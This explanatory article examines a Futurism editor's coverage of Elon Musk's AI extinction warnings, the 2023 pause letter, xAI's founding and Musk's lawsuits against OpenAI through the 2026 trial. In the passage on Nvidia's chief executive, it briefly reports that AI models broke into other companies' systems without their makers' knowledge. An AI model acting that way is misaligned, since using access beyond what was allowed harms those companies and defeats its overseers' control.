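# Victor Tangermann's coverage of Elon Musk's AI warnings, OpenAI lawsuits and xAI

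## Victor Tangermann, Futurism and Musk's history with AI

Victor Tangermann is a journalist and senior editor at Futurism, a US news site that covers technology and science. He regularly writes about Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence could end humanity, but he has also spent much of the time since then developing the technology. He co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026.

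The danger Musk describes is usually called existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. Musk's critics accuse him of inconsistency, saying that his conduct in AI contradicts what he claims to believe about this risk. His standard reply, the participation defence, is that AI will arrive whether or not he works on it, so it is better for him to take part than to watch.

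Three episodes have kept the argument going. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed the pause letter, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over OpenAI's restructuring from a nonprofit into a company with a for-profit arm open to investors. He also kept warning of extinction while xAI competed with the leading laboratories. Readers need to know something about what Musk had said and done beforehand to judge the charge in any of these cases, and something about how Tangermann works to judge his version of it.

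### Tangermann's job at Futurism

Tangermann has worked at Futurism since 2017, according to the site's author page, in a role that has expanded to include design, writing and, increasingly, editing. The page lists space exploration and advanced transport first among Tangermann's interests, followed by the effects of generative AI on society and democratic institutions, clean energy, physics, biology and "the vagaries of tech leadership". Musk is relevant to most of these topics, and Tangermann may well have come to him through rockets and cars at least as much as through AI.

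Futurism is a small site. Its *About Us* page lists an executive editor, a senior editor (Tangermann) and a handful of staff writers and contributors, who work for a New York company owned by the media group Recurrent Ventures. They mostly publish news, with some features and interviews and the occasional opinion piece. The page also promises a "gimlet-eyed perspective", so sardonic remarks in Futurism's news stories are deliberate. Advertising pays for most of this work, which gives the site an obvious incentive to write headlines that attract clicks.

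Tangermann's colleagues write about Musk and AI in much the same voice, so only a byline can establish that a view is his. For instance, Frank Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026), which covers Musk's reasons for building powerful AI before others do, is as scornful as its title suggests. Even a byline leaves some doubt, because Futurism's executive editor, Jon Christian, says on a staff page that his job often involves collaborating on reporting and commentary that colleagues sign. Any given joke or headline under Tangermann's byline could have started with someone else.

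### How a typical article is made

Tangermann's pieces are short. Futurism estimates a three-minute read for each of three published in September 2026, on the chipmaker Nvidia, Tesla's robotaxis and a documentary about Musk. The news in them comes from a television network's interview, a trade site's report and a post on X. Tangermann adds a pointed headline with a pun in small type above it, links to older Futurism stories for background, and asides on how seriously to take everyone involved.

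Tangermann's *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030* (2026) applies the method to an executive other than Musk. Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had publicly resigned. Coxon wrote on X that the people building the technology "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quoted that post alongside a rebuttal from Huang, whose company's chips do much of the world's AI computing. Tangermann's article followed eleven days later.

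It opens with reported fact. Coxon had quit, had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and had put the chance of AI killing all humans above ten percent. The public was ready to believe it, Tangermann adds, after a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems without their makers' knowledge. These two paragraphs contain four links, and all four lead to earlier Futurism stories. Comment comes in at this stage only through the adjectives: Coxon is "disillusioned", the warning "harrowing", the media coverage "breathless". (One of the four links goes to Futurism's own story about the resignation.)

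Tangermann then quotes Huang, who had told CBS News that there was no chance 2030 would be the end of the world and that scaring people was irresponsible. Tangermann credits CBS News and links to it, so readers can check the quotes.

Tangermann says readers should take Huang's remarks with "an enormous grain of salt", because Huang has so much riding on sales of AI hardware, although Tangermann also finds them a "moderately soothing take" after weeks of gloom. Tangermann thinks a superintelligent swarm may not wipe out humanity any time soon, but he sees good reasons to worry about autonomous weapons, "AI psychosis" (delusions that people develop or deepen while talking to chatbots) and pollution from data centres.

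Huang made a forecast in response to someone else's warning. Tangermann's headline presents it as a promise of good behaviour, which implies that Huang had planned to kill everyone and had agreed to wait. The headline works as a joke about a man who profits from AI, but as a summary of the news it would mislead the many people who read only headlines.

The suspicion of Huang's motives, by contrast, is ordinary. Axios had already pointed out, in much flatter language, that Huang has a vested interest in a cheerful account of AI's future. Huang was accusing the other side of the same thing, saying that fears about AI were designed to drum up cybersecurity business, and Coxon had insisted in the resignation post that it was not a marketing stunt. Suspicions about motives are a reason to look for better evidence, but neither they nor Tangermann's remark about the grain of salt settles whether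 AI will kill anyone by 2030.

The piece also gives a fair idea of where Tangermann stands on existential risk, which matters for the coverage of Musk. Tangermann is closer to agnostic about extinction than convinced it is imminent, worries a good deal about harms that are already here, and has a settled distrust of rich people who make pronouncements about AI. Tangermann therefore doesn't write as a believer angry that Musk has betrayed the cause. The piece treats Huang with that distrust for playing the danger down, and if Tangermann is even-handed, Musk should get about as much of it for playing the danger up.

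In practice, Musk starts at a greater disadvantage. *Elon Musk Seems Legitimately Shaken Over This New Documentary* (Tangermann, 2026) announced a film by the director Alex Gibney. One sentence near the top accuses Musk of offensive commentary, gutting humanitarian aid, exploiting workers, meddling in democracy, overpromising and underdelivering. Each charge has its own link, but five of the six go to Futurism, so readers have to go through another Futurism article to find the original evidence. The first evidence for the headline's claim that Musk seems shaken is a post by the journalist David Sirota, who wrote that Musk was "freaking out". Sirota was also praising the film, so he is hardly a neutral witness.

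Tangermann is just as sceptical of Musk's businesses outside AI. In *There's a Huge Economic Problem With Tesla's Cybercabs*, Tangermann (2026) agreed with Fred Lambert of the electric-vehicle site Electrek that Tesla would never sell its robotaxis to fleet owners if running them made money.

The tone also predates xAI. In August 2022 Tangermann published a story headlined *Friend of Elon Musk Says He's Surrounded by Sycophants and Yes Men*, which follows the same pattern of putting somebody else's remark about Musk in the bluntest available form. The headline is about the people around Musk, not his warnings about AI, so it cannot show whether Tangermann once took those warnings more seriously. But it counts against the idea that Tangermann became critical of Musk only when Musk began competing with OpenAI.

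### Musk and AI up to 2022

Musk's interest in AI predates his public warnings about it. Isaacson (2023), in an extract from his biography of Musk published by TIME, begins the story in 2012, when Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build computers that could learn to think like humans, and the two men got on at once.

In October 2014, Musk said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon" and suggested that intelligent machines could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). Journalists still quote the remark. On the day Musk announced xAI in July 2023, a Fortune headline contrasted it with the new company (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). The contrast between Musk's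 warnings and his business is easy to find in past coverage, and Futurism is not the only outlet to have drawn it.

Musk co-founded OpenAI in late 2015, about a year after the demon remark. It was a nonprofit with a mission to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The wording appears in Brown's Inverse article *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'*. A critic could already have called Musk inconsistent for helping to build the technology he had called a demon. But the nonprofit form gave him an answer. If the worry is that somebody will build dangerous AI carelessly, for money, then a laboratory that does not need to make money is at least reasonable to try. The participation defence was there in substance from the beginning, with a condition about who should participate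 and why.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and there are two accounts of why. The stated reason was a conflict of interest, as Tesla was expanding its own work on AI and Musk said this clashed with his role at OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). Even in this more innocent account, Musk was developing AI at a company he ran for profit.

In the rival account, Musk lost a fight for control. A September article in Fortune (2023), citing the news outlet Semafor, reported that he offered to lead OpenAI and walked away when the others turned him down. OpenAI gave a more detailed and more heated account in a December 2024 post. It said that Musk had wanted a for-profit structure in 2017, had demanded majority equity and full control, and had left, predicting failure, when he did not get them. The post reproduces the registration of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social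 purpose, which OpenAI says Musk created on 15 September 2017 as its proposed new form. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* (2026) relays another co-founder's recollection that the leading figures met in late August 2017, a few weeks before that registration.

OpenAI published the post while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and Brockman is one of its founders, so neither is a disinterested source. But the story of the failed bid appeared in print in 2023, before Musk had sued anyone at OpenAI, so it is hard to dismiss as something the company invented for court. The registration is also dated and does not depend on anyone's memory. It supports the claim that a for-profit OpenAI was an active plan in 2017, but it cannot show how much of that company Musk insisted on owning. The two accounts are compatible, because Musk could have lost an argument over control and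 also had a real conflict of interest, and he may have preferred to mention only the conflict.

If OpenAI's version of the dispute over control is right, Musk had no objection in principle to a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, which makes his later complaints about the restructuring look inconsistent. It casts much less doubt on his sincerity about the danger. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to want control of it, but so does someone who simply likes being in charge, and the events of 2017 are consistent with both motives.

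Later in 2018 Musk sounded close to giving up. On Joe Rogan's podcast he said that AI was not necessarily bad but would be outside human control, and that people would use it as a weapon against each other. He said he had tried to persuade others to slow AI down and regulate it, without success. Fox Business titled its article *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*. The participation defence needs this fatalism as a premise. While Musk thought warnings might stop or slow AI, he had an alternative to building it, but once he decided they would not, he could only join in or stand aside.

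Musk's attitude to OpenAI soured more slowly. In August 2018, six months after leaving the board, he was still congratulating it. By 2020 he was complaining on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open" and that he had no control over it, which Brown described as a change of tone. He was also calling for regulation. In March 2023, the month he signed the pause letter, Fortune reported that he was attacking ChatGPT, by then a popular success, as "woke" and OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

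## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

Musk was already recruiting for a rival to OpenAI when he signed the pause letter, and the press had reported it. At the end of February 2023, The Information reported that he was putting together a team to build a chatbot with fewer restrictions on divisive subjects than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched the previous November. The next day Musk posted a meme with a dog in it, and Lessin, who had co-written the story, wrote in *Elon Musk's BasedAI and the AI Culture Wars* that Musk had confirmed it. Prakash (2023) covered the report for Fortune on 28 February in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company*.

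These early reports were about politics rather than human extinction. Musk thought ChatGPT was "woke" and wanted a chatbot that wasn't. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI*, published in TIME on 3 March, that experts found the plan "ludicrous".

Six days later, on 9 March, X.AI Corporation was founded in Nevada, with Musk as a director. *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (IndustryWeek, 2023) took that date from the state filing, which surfaced only on Friday 14 April. The pause letter came out about three weeks after Musk founded the company and two weeks before the public learned of it.

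### What the signatories asked for

News of the letter broke on 29 March. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) and *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) both named Musk, the most famous signatory, in their headlines, so he became the person most associated with a letter that another organisation had written.

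The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. As quoted in The Verge's report, *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, the pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories also wanted independent regulators to make sure that future systems would be safe to deploy. They sought to halt the race to train ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general.

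Two of these details matter for judging Musk. The signatories wanted a joint pause that outsiders could check, not for any one laboratory to stop alone. The terms also allowed a company with no model close to GPT-4 to hire staff, buy equipment and train smaller systems throughout the six months.

### Processors, "TruthGPT" and the launch

About two weeks after the letter, Business Insider's *Elon Musk's AI ambitions for Twitter* (2023) reported that Twitter, which Musk had owned since the previous October, had bought around 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do most of the arithmetic in training an AI model. Digital Trends put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

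According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, the project involved a generative model, and a source took the purchase as a sign that Musk was "committed" to it. Twitter had also hired two former DeepMind researchers more than a month earlier, before the letter. The evidence on the chips is a little weaker. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project* mentioned other possible uses, such as improving Twitter's search and advertising, which a social network might want without intending to compete with OpenAI.

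That reading lasted less than a week. The Nevada filing surfaced on 14 April, and the next day TechCentral's *Musk plans AI start-up to rival OpenAI, FT says* (2023) carried an agency summary of a Financial Times story about the new company. Musk then told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT. The charge of inconsistency was in national headlines within three weeks of the letter: the headline of Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), an Associated Press story, adds that the announcement came "just weeks after calling for A.I. development to be stalled".

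Musk argued for the project on safety grounds, telling Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of it. In February, the case for the company had been that ChatGPT was too "woke". The public therefore heard about the political motive first, but that doesn't prove Musk made up the safety case later, since he had been warning about AI for nearly nine years.

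The argument is weak because it assumes that an AI would protect whatever it finds interesting, and curiosity does not reliably lead to protection. Collectors were very interested in the great auk and helped drive it to extinction. An AI might also find something else more interesting than people, or decide that it needed only a few people to study. Musk may have had a fuller argument than he could fit into a television interview, but there he expressed a hope about how a curious AI would behave and gave no method for making it behave that way.

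Musk announced xAI on 12 July. Its stated goal was "to understand the true nature of the universe", and the founding team included researchers from DeepMind, Google Research and Microsoft. xAI described itself as separate from X Corp, Twitter's parent company, but said it would work closely with Twitter and Tesla. McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* that Musk, in a Twitter discussion two days after the announcement, said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

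In August, Farrow (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, a long New Yorker article about the US government's dependence on Musk, that Musk had been working on his AI venture while calling for the pause. Two days later, Business Insider covered that point in a separate article, *Elon Musk was reportedly working on his AI company* (2023). Anyone could have worked out the basic chronology in April by comparing the date on the Nevada filing with the date of the letter.

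### Futurism's coverage

Maggie Harrison Dupré, not Tangermann, wrote Futurism's launch-day story, *Elon Musk Launches AI Company, Promises to Unlock Secrets of Reality*. It draws on Musk's tweets, xAI's website and The Verge's account of the team. Dupré makes fun of the company's grand purpose ("It's giving intro-level philosophy course") and of Musk's delight that the numbers in the launch date, 7-12-23, add up to 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Dupré complains that the mission is vague, but doesn't mention the pause letter, so the story doesn't accuse Musk of inconsistency. It quotes Musk's safety argument and grants that there are "a lot of bright minds involved".

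Dupré's jokes don't show what Tangermann thought about the letter or xAI in 2023, but Tangermann did write about a later attempt to slow AI down. In *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future*, published on 14 September 2026, Tangermann (2026) criticised President Trump for disliking the idea of a slowdown, which Musk supported, and for wanting to press on and beat China. The headline is much more alarming than Tangermann's article later that month on Nvidia's chief executive, in which Tangermann was fairly relaxed about extinction. It also suggests that Tangermann broadly favoured slowing down, at least by 2026. Someone who holds that view has reason to wish that the laboratories had listened in 2023, whatever Musk's motives were for signing. But the article came three years and a great deal of AI progress after the letter, so it can't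 establish what Tangermann thought of the letter.

### Calling for a pause while building

The simplest version of the charge is that nobody can sincerely want AI development to stop while starting an AI company. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made roughly this point in 2024, when xAI was raising money and hiring. As Fortune (2024) reported, LeCun mocked Musk for recruiting people to work on something that Musk also said was dangerous enough to stop. (LeCun worked for a competitor and thought the extinction fears were overblown in any case.)

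It's a good joke, but signing the letter and founding xAI are consistent if the pause was meant to be a joint one. Suppose Musk most wanted every laboratory to stop, but would rather join the race than let OpenAI and Google race without him. He would then sign the letter and also start a company in case nobody stopped. Governments often do this with weapons, proposing mutual limits while they go on building.

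Musk's explanation at the launch fits this pattern. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think it realistic, which is the participation defence applied to a particular failed pause. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) recalls this reasoning as "fairly straightforward".

Musk was recruiting for xAI in February 2023 and had a company by 9 March, so he cannot say that he turned to building AI only after he had called for a pause and the other laboratories had refused. He has to say that he expected them to refuse and prepared for it. That is believable, because he had said as early as 2018 that his attempts to slow AI down had failed.

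The defence is too easy to satisfy. An opportunistic Musk, whose first choice was for OpenAI to stop while xAI caught up, would have signed the same letter and founded the same company in the same month. A sincere Musk would have acted differently only if the leading laboratories had agreed to stop and xAI had then reached the point where it, too, had to hold back, which never happened. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, wrote six months after the letter that companies and consumers had "only accelerated" their adoption of AI.

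### What Musk stood to gain

Critics who suspected Musk of opportunism had a better argument than LeCun's. Business Insider opened its April article on the processors with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the suspicion that some people calling for a pause were acting out of self-interest. The site suggested that Musk's chips were an example. Digital Trends reported that some observers thought a pause would slow everyone else down and make it easier for Musk to catch up.

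When xAI launched in July, Hoffman called Musk "one of the great entrepreneurs of our time" and said that Musk had the credentials to advance AI, but he still criticized the call for a pause, according to Fortune (2023). Hoffman had his own reasons to want development to continue, since he had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded the start-up Inflection AI.

Musk still had a conflict of interest. The proposed limit at GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back immediately, while a company founded that month would have had at least half a year before the limit affected it. In practice it would have had longer, as Fortune noted in May 2024 that Grok still did not score at the top of the rankings for abilities such as reasoning and translation. The GPT-4 threshold means Musk did not break the letter's terms, but also that those terms would have barely restricted him.

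There were innocent reasons to limit the pause to the most powerful systems. If those systems are the most dangerous, a pause should start with them, and any newcomer, not just Musk, would have benefited. Musk's stake in the pause is also no argument against it. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, and very few of them can have been planning to start a chatbot company.

Musk's plans were partly public before the letter appeared, so the complaint that he kept them quiet is only half right. He had acknowledged in February that he was recruiting, and TIME had covered the plan. But he signed as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and the list of signatories did not show that he was also the director of a three-week-old AI company. No journalist could report the company's existence until the filing surfaced in April. A scientist who signed a public appeal to halt a rival's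 drug trials while setting up a drug company would be expected to mention it, even if the trade press had already heard rumours.

In June, a month before the launch, Musk said he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause, Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. If that is true, it weakens the catch-up theory, because he would not have expected the letter to hold up OpenAI. But he said so only after the letter had failed, when he had nothing to lose by saying it.

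Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4 either. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among technology executives. Mollman also reported remarks by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the same collective action problem, in which each company loses ground by stopping alone, even if all of them would be better off stopping together. It is not insincere to sign a petition that one expects to fail, and people often do so to put a view on record or to make it easier for others to voice it.

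Still, Musk, unlike Tegmark, had an AI company to protect. If he was sure that the pause would never happen, he could call for one without risking having to observe it. His signature would have been much harder to dismiss if he had put X.AI's name beside it and publicly promised that the company would stop when the others did.

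## Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman on 29 February 2024, seven months after he announced xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024) reported that he accused them of putting profit ahead of benefiting humanity. He also said that OpenAI's close relationship with its investor Microsoft had undermined its original plan to create open-source technology free of corporate priorities.

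Musk's case rested on his claim that when he bankrolled OpenAI, he secured an agreement with Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, to keep it a nonprofit (ABC News, *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*). A judge could rule on that claim without deciding whether AI might end humanity. Some people with no stake in xAI took the claim seriously. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the large AI companies, said that Musk "has a point" (TheStreet, *Gary Marcus says Elon Musk ‘has a point’ with latest lawsuit*, 2024).

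### The emails and the second suit

OpenAI responded on 5 March with a blog post. *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quoted the company's objection that Musk "sued us when we started making meaningful progress". OpenAI also published old emails between Musk and his co-founders. *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted a comment concluding from the emails that Musk would have accepted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he was in charge of it. Altman suspected that Musk was suing to get OpenAI's proprietary technology.

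The emails weaken Musk's claim about the promise less. People who discuss changing an arrangement but fail to agree can still be bound by the old one. If the 2017 talks collapsed because nobody would give Musk control, OpenAI was still a nonprofit when they ended, and whatever its founders had promised its donors still stood.

Musk dropped the suit in June 2024, just before a scheduled hearing, and gave no explanation. On 5 August he filed another in federal court. The new complaint again claimed breach of contract, but AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists two other claims for the case, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit. Musk said that he had given money to a charity and that the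 people running it had turned it into a business and got rich.

OpenAI moved to dismiss this suit too, and in October Hetzner (2024) was already pessimistic about it in *Elon Musk’s chances against OpenAI look grim*. Musk nevertheless expanded the suit, calling OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon" in the new version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in December, citing the Wall Street Journal. The insult is odd coming from a disappointed donor, because a company that paralyses a market mostly hurts its competitors, while a charity that strays from its purpose lets down the public.

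### The offer for the nonprofit

Musk was suing OpenAI in February 2025. That month he offered about $97 billion for the nonprofit that controlled it, and Altman turned him down, as Martins (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman attacks aim at Elon Musk in latest X posts*.

The offer would have given Musk, who owns xAI, control of its best-known competitor, which OpenAI said he had wanted since 2017. But it would also have given the nonprofit an enormous sum to spend on its mission, and it put a public price on the nonprofit's control of OpenAI when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Anyone who feared that the nonprofit would give up that control too cheaply had reason to welcome a high offer, even from Musk. Still, the bid is hard to reconcile with a lawsuit about keeping OpenAI from people who might profit from it.

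In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge for permission to weigh in on Musk's side, in a request filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. One of them called Altman a "person of low integrity", according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). The former employees may have had grievances of their own, but unlike Musk, they did not own a rival AI lab.

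While his lawsuit against OpenAI continued, Musk threatened in August to sue Apple, saying that its App Store rankings favoured ChatGPT over Grok. Belanger (2025), in *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*, suspected that the insults Musk and Altman then traded had more to do with an impending court order than with the rankings. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, and in January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed Musk's case to go forward. According to Tubefilter's *Elon Musk is suing his biggest AI rival over its “ill-gotten gains”* (2026), the remaining case rested on Musk's contribution of about $38 million, advice and the credibility of his name, and on his claim that he had been assured OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

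### What Musk asked for

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion and remove Altman and Brockman. He also sought a sum that Futurism put at $130 billion, Local News Matters at up to $134 billion, and Fortune (2026) at $150 billion.

Even the middle figure is about 3,500 times what Musk gave. It is so large because he asked for disgorgement, which makes defendants hand over what they gained, regardless of what the plaintiff lost. Shortly before the trial, he said he wanted none of it for himself and it should go to "the OpenAI charity". Local News Matters pointed out that nobody had yet explained how that would work.

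That rules out the idea that Musk sued for the money, but he could still have sued to gain a competitive advantage. OpenAI would have lost its leaders and its corporate structure while preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI would have gained from the disruption even if Musk received no money.

Musk also seems to have been willing to drop the case. The Ringer (2026) relayed reports that he contacted OpenAI's founders two days before the trial to suggest a settlement. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America". The message was angry, but that doesn't mean he made up his complaint, since people who believe they have been cheated are often angry.

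### The testimony

Musk, the first witness, told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and offered *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" (someone who unfairly prefers his own species). In this account, Musk helped found OpenAI because he did not want people who thought like Page to control AI.

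Musk said repeatedly that he could have set OpenAI up as an ordinary company, like his others. "I deliberately chose this," he testified, "for the public good" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". Musk said he had given them "$38 million of essentially free funding", which they used to create a company worth $800 billion (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026).

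A text message from Musk to Altman is some of the best evidence that Musk meant what he said about the danger of AI. In 2023 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI would probably not have happened without him and that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised for being hurtful, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". Fortune (2026) published the exchange when it came into evidence. Musk was not addressing a jury when he wrote the message, so it carries more weight than the same sentiment in testimony, although he was writing to a competitor in the year he founded xAI.

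On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk about emails from before OpenAI existed in which Musk considered whether it would be better as a standard for-profit company. PBS reported that Musk repeatedly pushed back on the questions. According to Quartz (2026), he acknowledged knowing about early discussions of a for-profit structure but said Altman had assured him at the time that no conversion would happen. OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

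Other witnesses helped Musk's case more than his own testimony did. On one day the jury heard from a former employee who had worked on safety, a board member who had voted to fire Altman in 2023, and an expert on how nonprofits should be run. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers also questioned Brockman about his stake, the size of which clearly supported their point about enrichment.

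Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and to control it, through a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted that control to pass to his children when he died (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). If that is accurate, Musk planned to keep AI out of the wrong hands by keeping control of it in his family. But the jury had only Altman's word for parts of this, and his honesty was in dispute. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

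Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge, also had doubts about Musk. Before the jury came in one day, she told the lawyers that "despite these risks" he was creating a company "in the exact same space". She had come to the charge of inconsistency on her own, though she did not ask the jury to rule on it.

### The verdict and the trade-secrets case

On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims after about two hours. They found he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

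The finding that Musk missed the deadline did not resolve the merits of the case. Fortune, drawing on an analysis by its reporter Jeremy Kahn, had identified the main questions as whether Altman's and Brockman's communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether the restructuring then broke it. The jury may have thought that OpenAI's founders kept their promises, or that they broke them and Musk should have complained sooner.

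OpenAI claims more than this on its website. It calls Musk's lawsuits "baseless" and says that the jury found against him after "carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". The jurors did hear weeks of evidence, but they decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI also says that the court has "affirmed" the verdict. Lawyers usually use that word for an appeal court's decision, although it loosely describes what the trial judge did when she adopted the jury's advice.

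Musk's delay in suing bears on his motive as well as on whether he met the legal deadline. Such deadlines usually start when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the wrong. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk was publicly complaining about the company by 2020, but he did not sue until 2024, when ChatGPT was famous and he had a competitor to it. Musk says he trusted the assurances he had been given. That may be true, but a donor whose main concern was the charity had good reason to sue while OpenAI could still easily change course.

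xAI was meanwhile suing OpenAI in its own name, for stealing trade secrets. On 15 June another federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). By July judges had thrown it out twice and OpenAI was asking for $1 million in legal fees. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, noted that Apple had just sued OpenAI over trade secrets as well. Musk's company sued here as a business protecting its property, and nobody needed to invoke the fate of civilisation. This loss went to the substance of the accusation in a way that the May verdict did not.

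### Futurism on Musk and Altman

Tangermann's colleagues wrote the Futurism courtroom stories that raise Musk's conflict of interest most directly. Wilkins (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Got Badly Humiliated in Court*, summarised Musk's complaint about profit-seeking and added, "nevermind the fact that Musk also runs his own for-profit AI company". (Wilkins also wrongly placed the trial in San Francisco, which is across the bay from the courthouse.) Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, an article on Murati's testimony, similarly mentioned xAI in brackets and told readers to "make of his motivations what you will".

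Harrison Dupré was much harder on Altman in the same piece, referring to his "long-alleged perfidy" and responding to the story about the safety board with "Yikes!" In another article, *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*, she treated Altman as Wilkins had treated Musk. A Futurism reader who followed the trial would have come away with a low opinion of both men.

None of this can be attributed to Tangermann, whose attitude to Altman comes through in articles on other subjects. In August 2026, three months after the verdict, *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) described Altman as "public enemy number one" among people angry about data centres. *Panicked Sam Altman Reverses Position as Walls Close In* (Tangermann, 2026), published in November, covered Altman's change of mind on whether it makes sense for people to run AI models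 at home. The summary notes that the change came after the election.

Tangermann also accuses Altman of inconsistency, though on weaker grounds than he accuses Musk, since changing one's mind about home computers is hardly a betrayal of principle. His headlines describe the two men in similar language. They call Altman "rattled" and then "panicked", and a September headline called Musk "legitimately shaken" by a documentary. Tangermann seems to enjoy showing powerful men losing their composure, whichever side of the lawsuit they were on. That is evidence that he doesn't hold a grudge against Musk alone, although neither Altman article can show what he thought of Musk's legal claims.

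### A rival's motive and a donor's claim

Wilkins writes "nevermind" as if Musk's ownership of xAI answered the lawsuit. Suppose a restaurant owner gives money to a soup kitchen, which then starts charging for dinner. The owner would be glad to have one less competitor, but that doesn't affect whether the soup kitchen misused the donation. Similarly, OpenAI argues that Musk sued to hobble a competitor, which may well be true, but Musk could still have been right about the promise.

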